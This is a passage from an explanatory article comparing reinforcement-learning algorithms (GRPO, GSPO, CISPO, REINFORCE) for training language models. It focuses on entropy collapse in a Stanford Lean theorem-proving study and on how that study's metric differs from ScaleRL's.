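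Verma concludes from runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B that GSPO is the safer default, but that plain GRPO did not always collapse under conservative settings. GSPO's accuracy in those runs rose about fourfold while entropy fell, so lower entropy again accompanied better results.

The clearest evidence that entropy can collapse under CISPO comes from a Stanford group that adopted it because of ScaleRL. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* trained a 7B model to write machine-checkable proofs in the language Lean, using 3,323 theorems and eight attempts at each per round. It compared three methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each. CISPO, with a cap of 4 and no lower bound, solved the fewest theorems, and its entropy collapsed fastest. The best method was a form of REINFORCE that trains only on correct proofs, and only for theorems the model solves in at most half of its attempts.

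CISPO did no better when the researchers added a second model that wrote practice theorems and earned rewards for those the prover solved sometimes but not too often. After its entropy collapsed, the prover tended to solve a practice theorem either every time or never, so the second model had almost nothing to learn from.

This result is compatible with ScaleRL's because the two studies measured different things. The Stanford group counted a theorem as solved if any attempt during training succeeded, which rewards variety much as pass@k does when $k$ is very large. Khatri and colleagues measured average accuracy, which can keep rising while the model's attempts become more alike. The Stanford experiment did not include DAPO or GSPO, so it doesn't show whether either would have kept more variety than CISPO.
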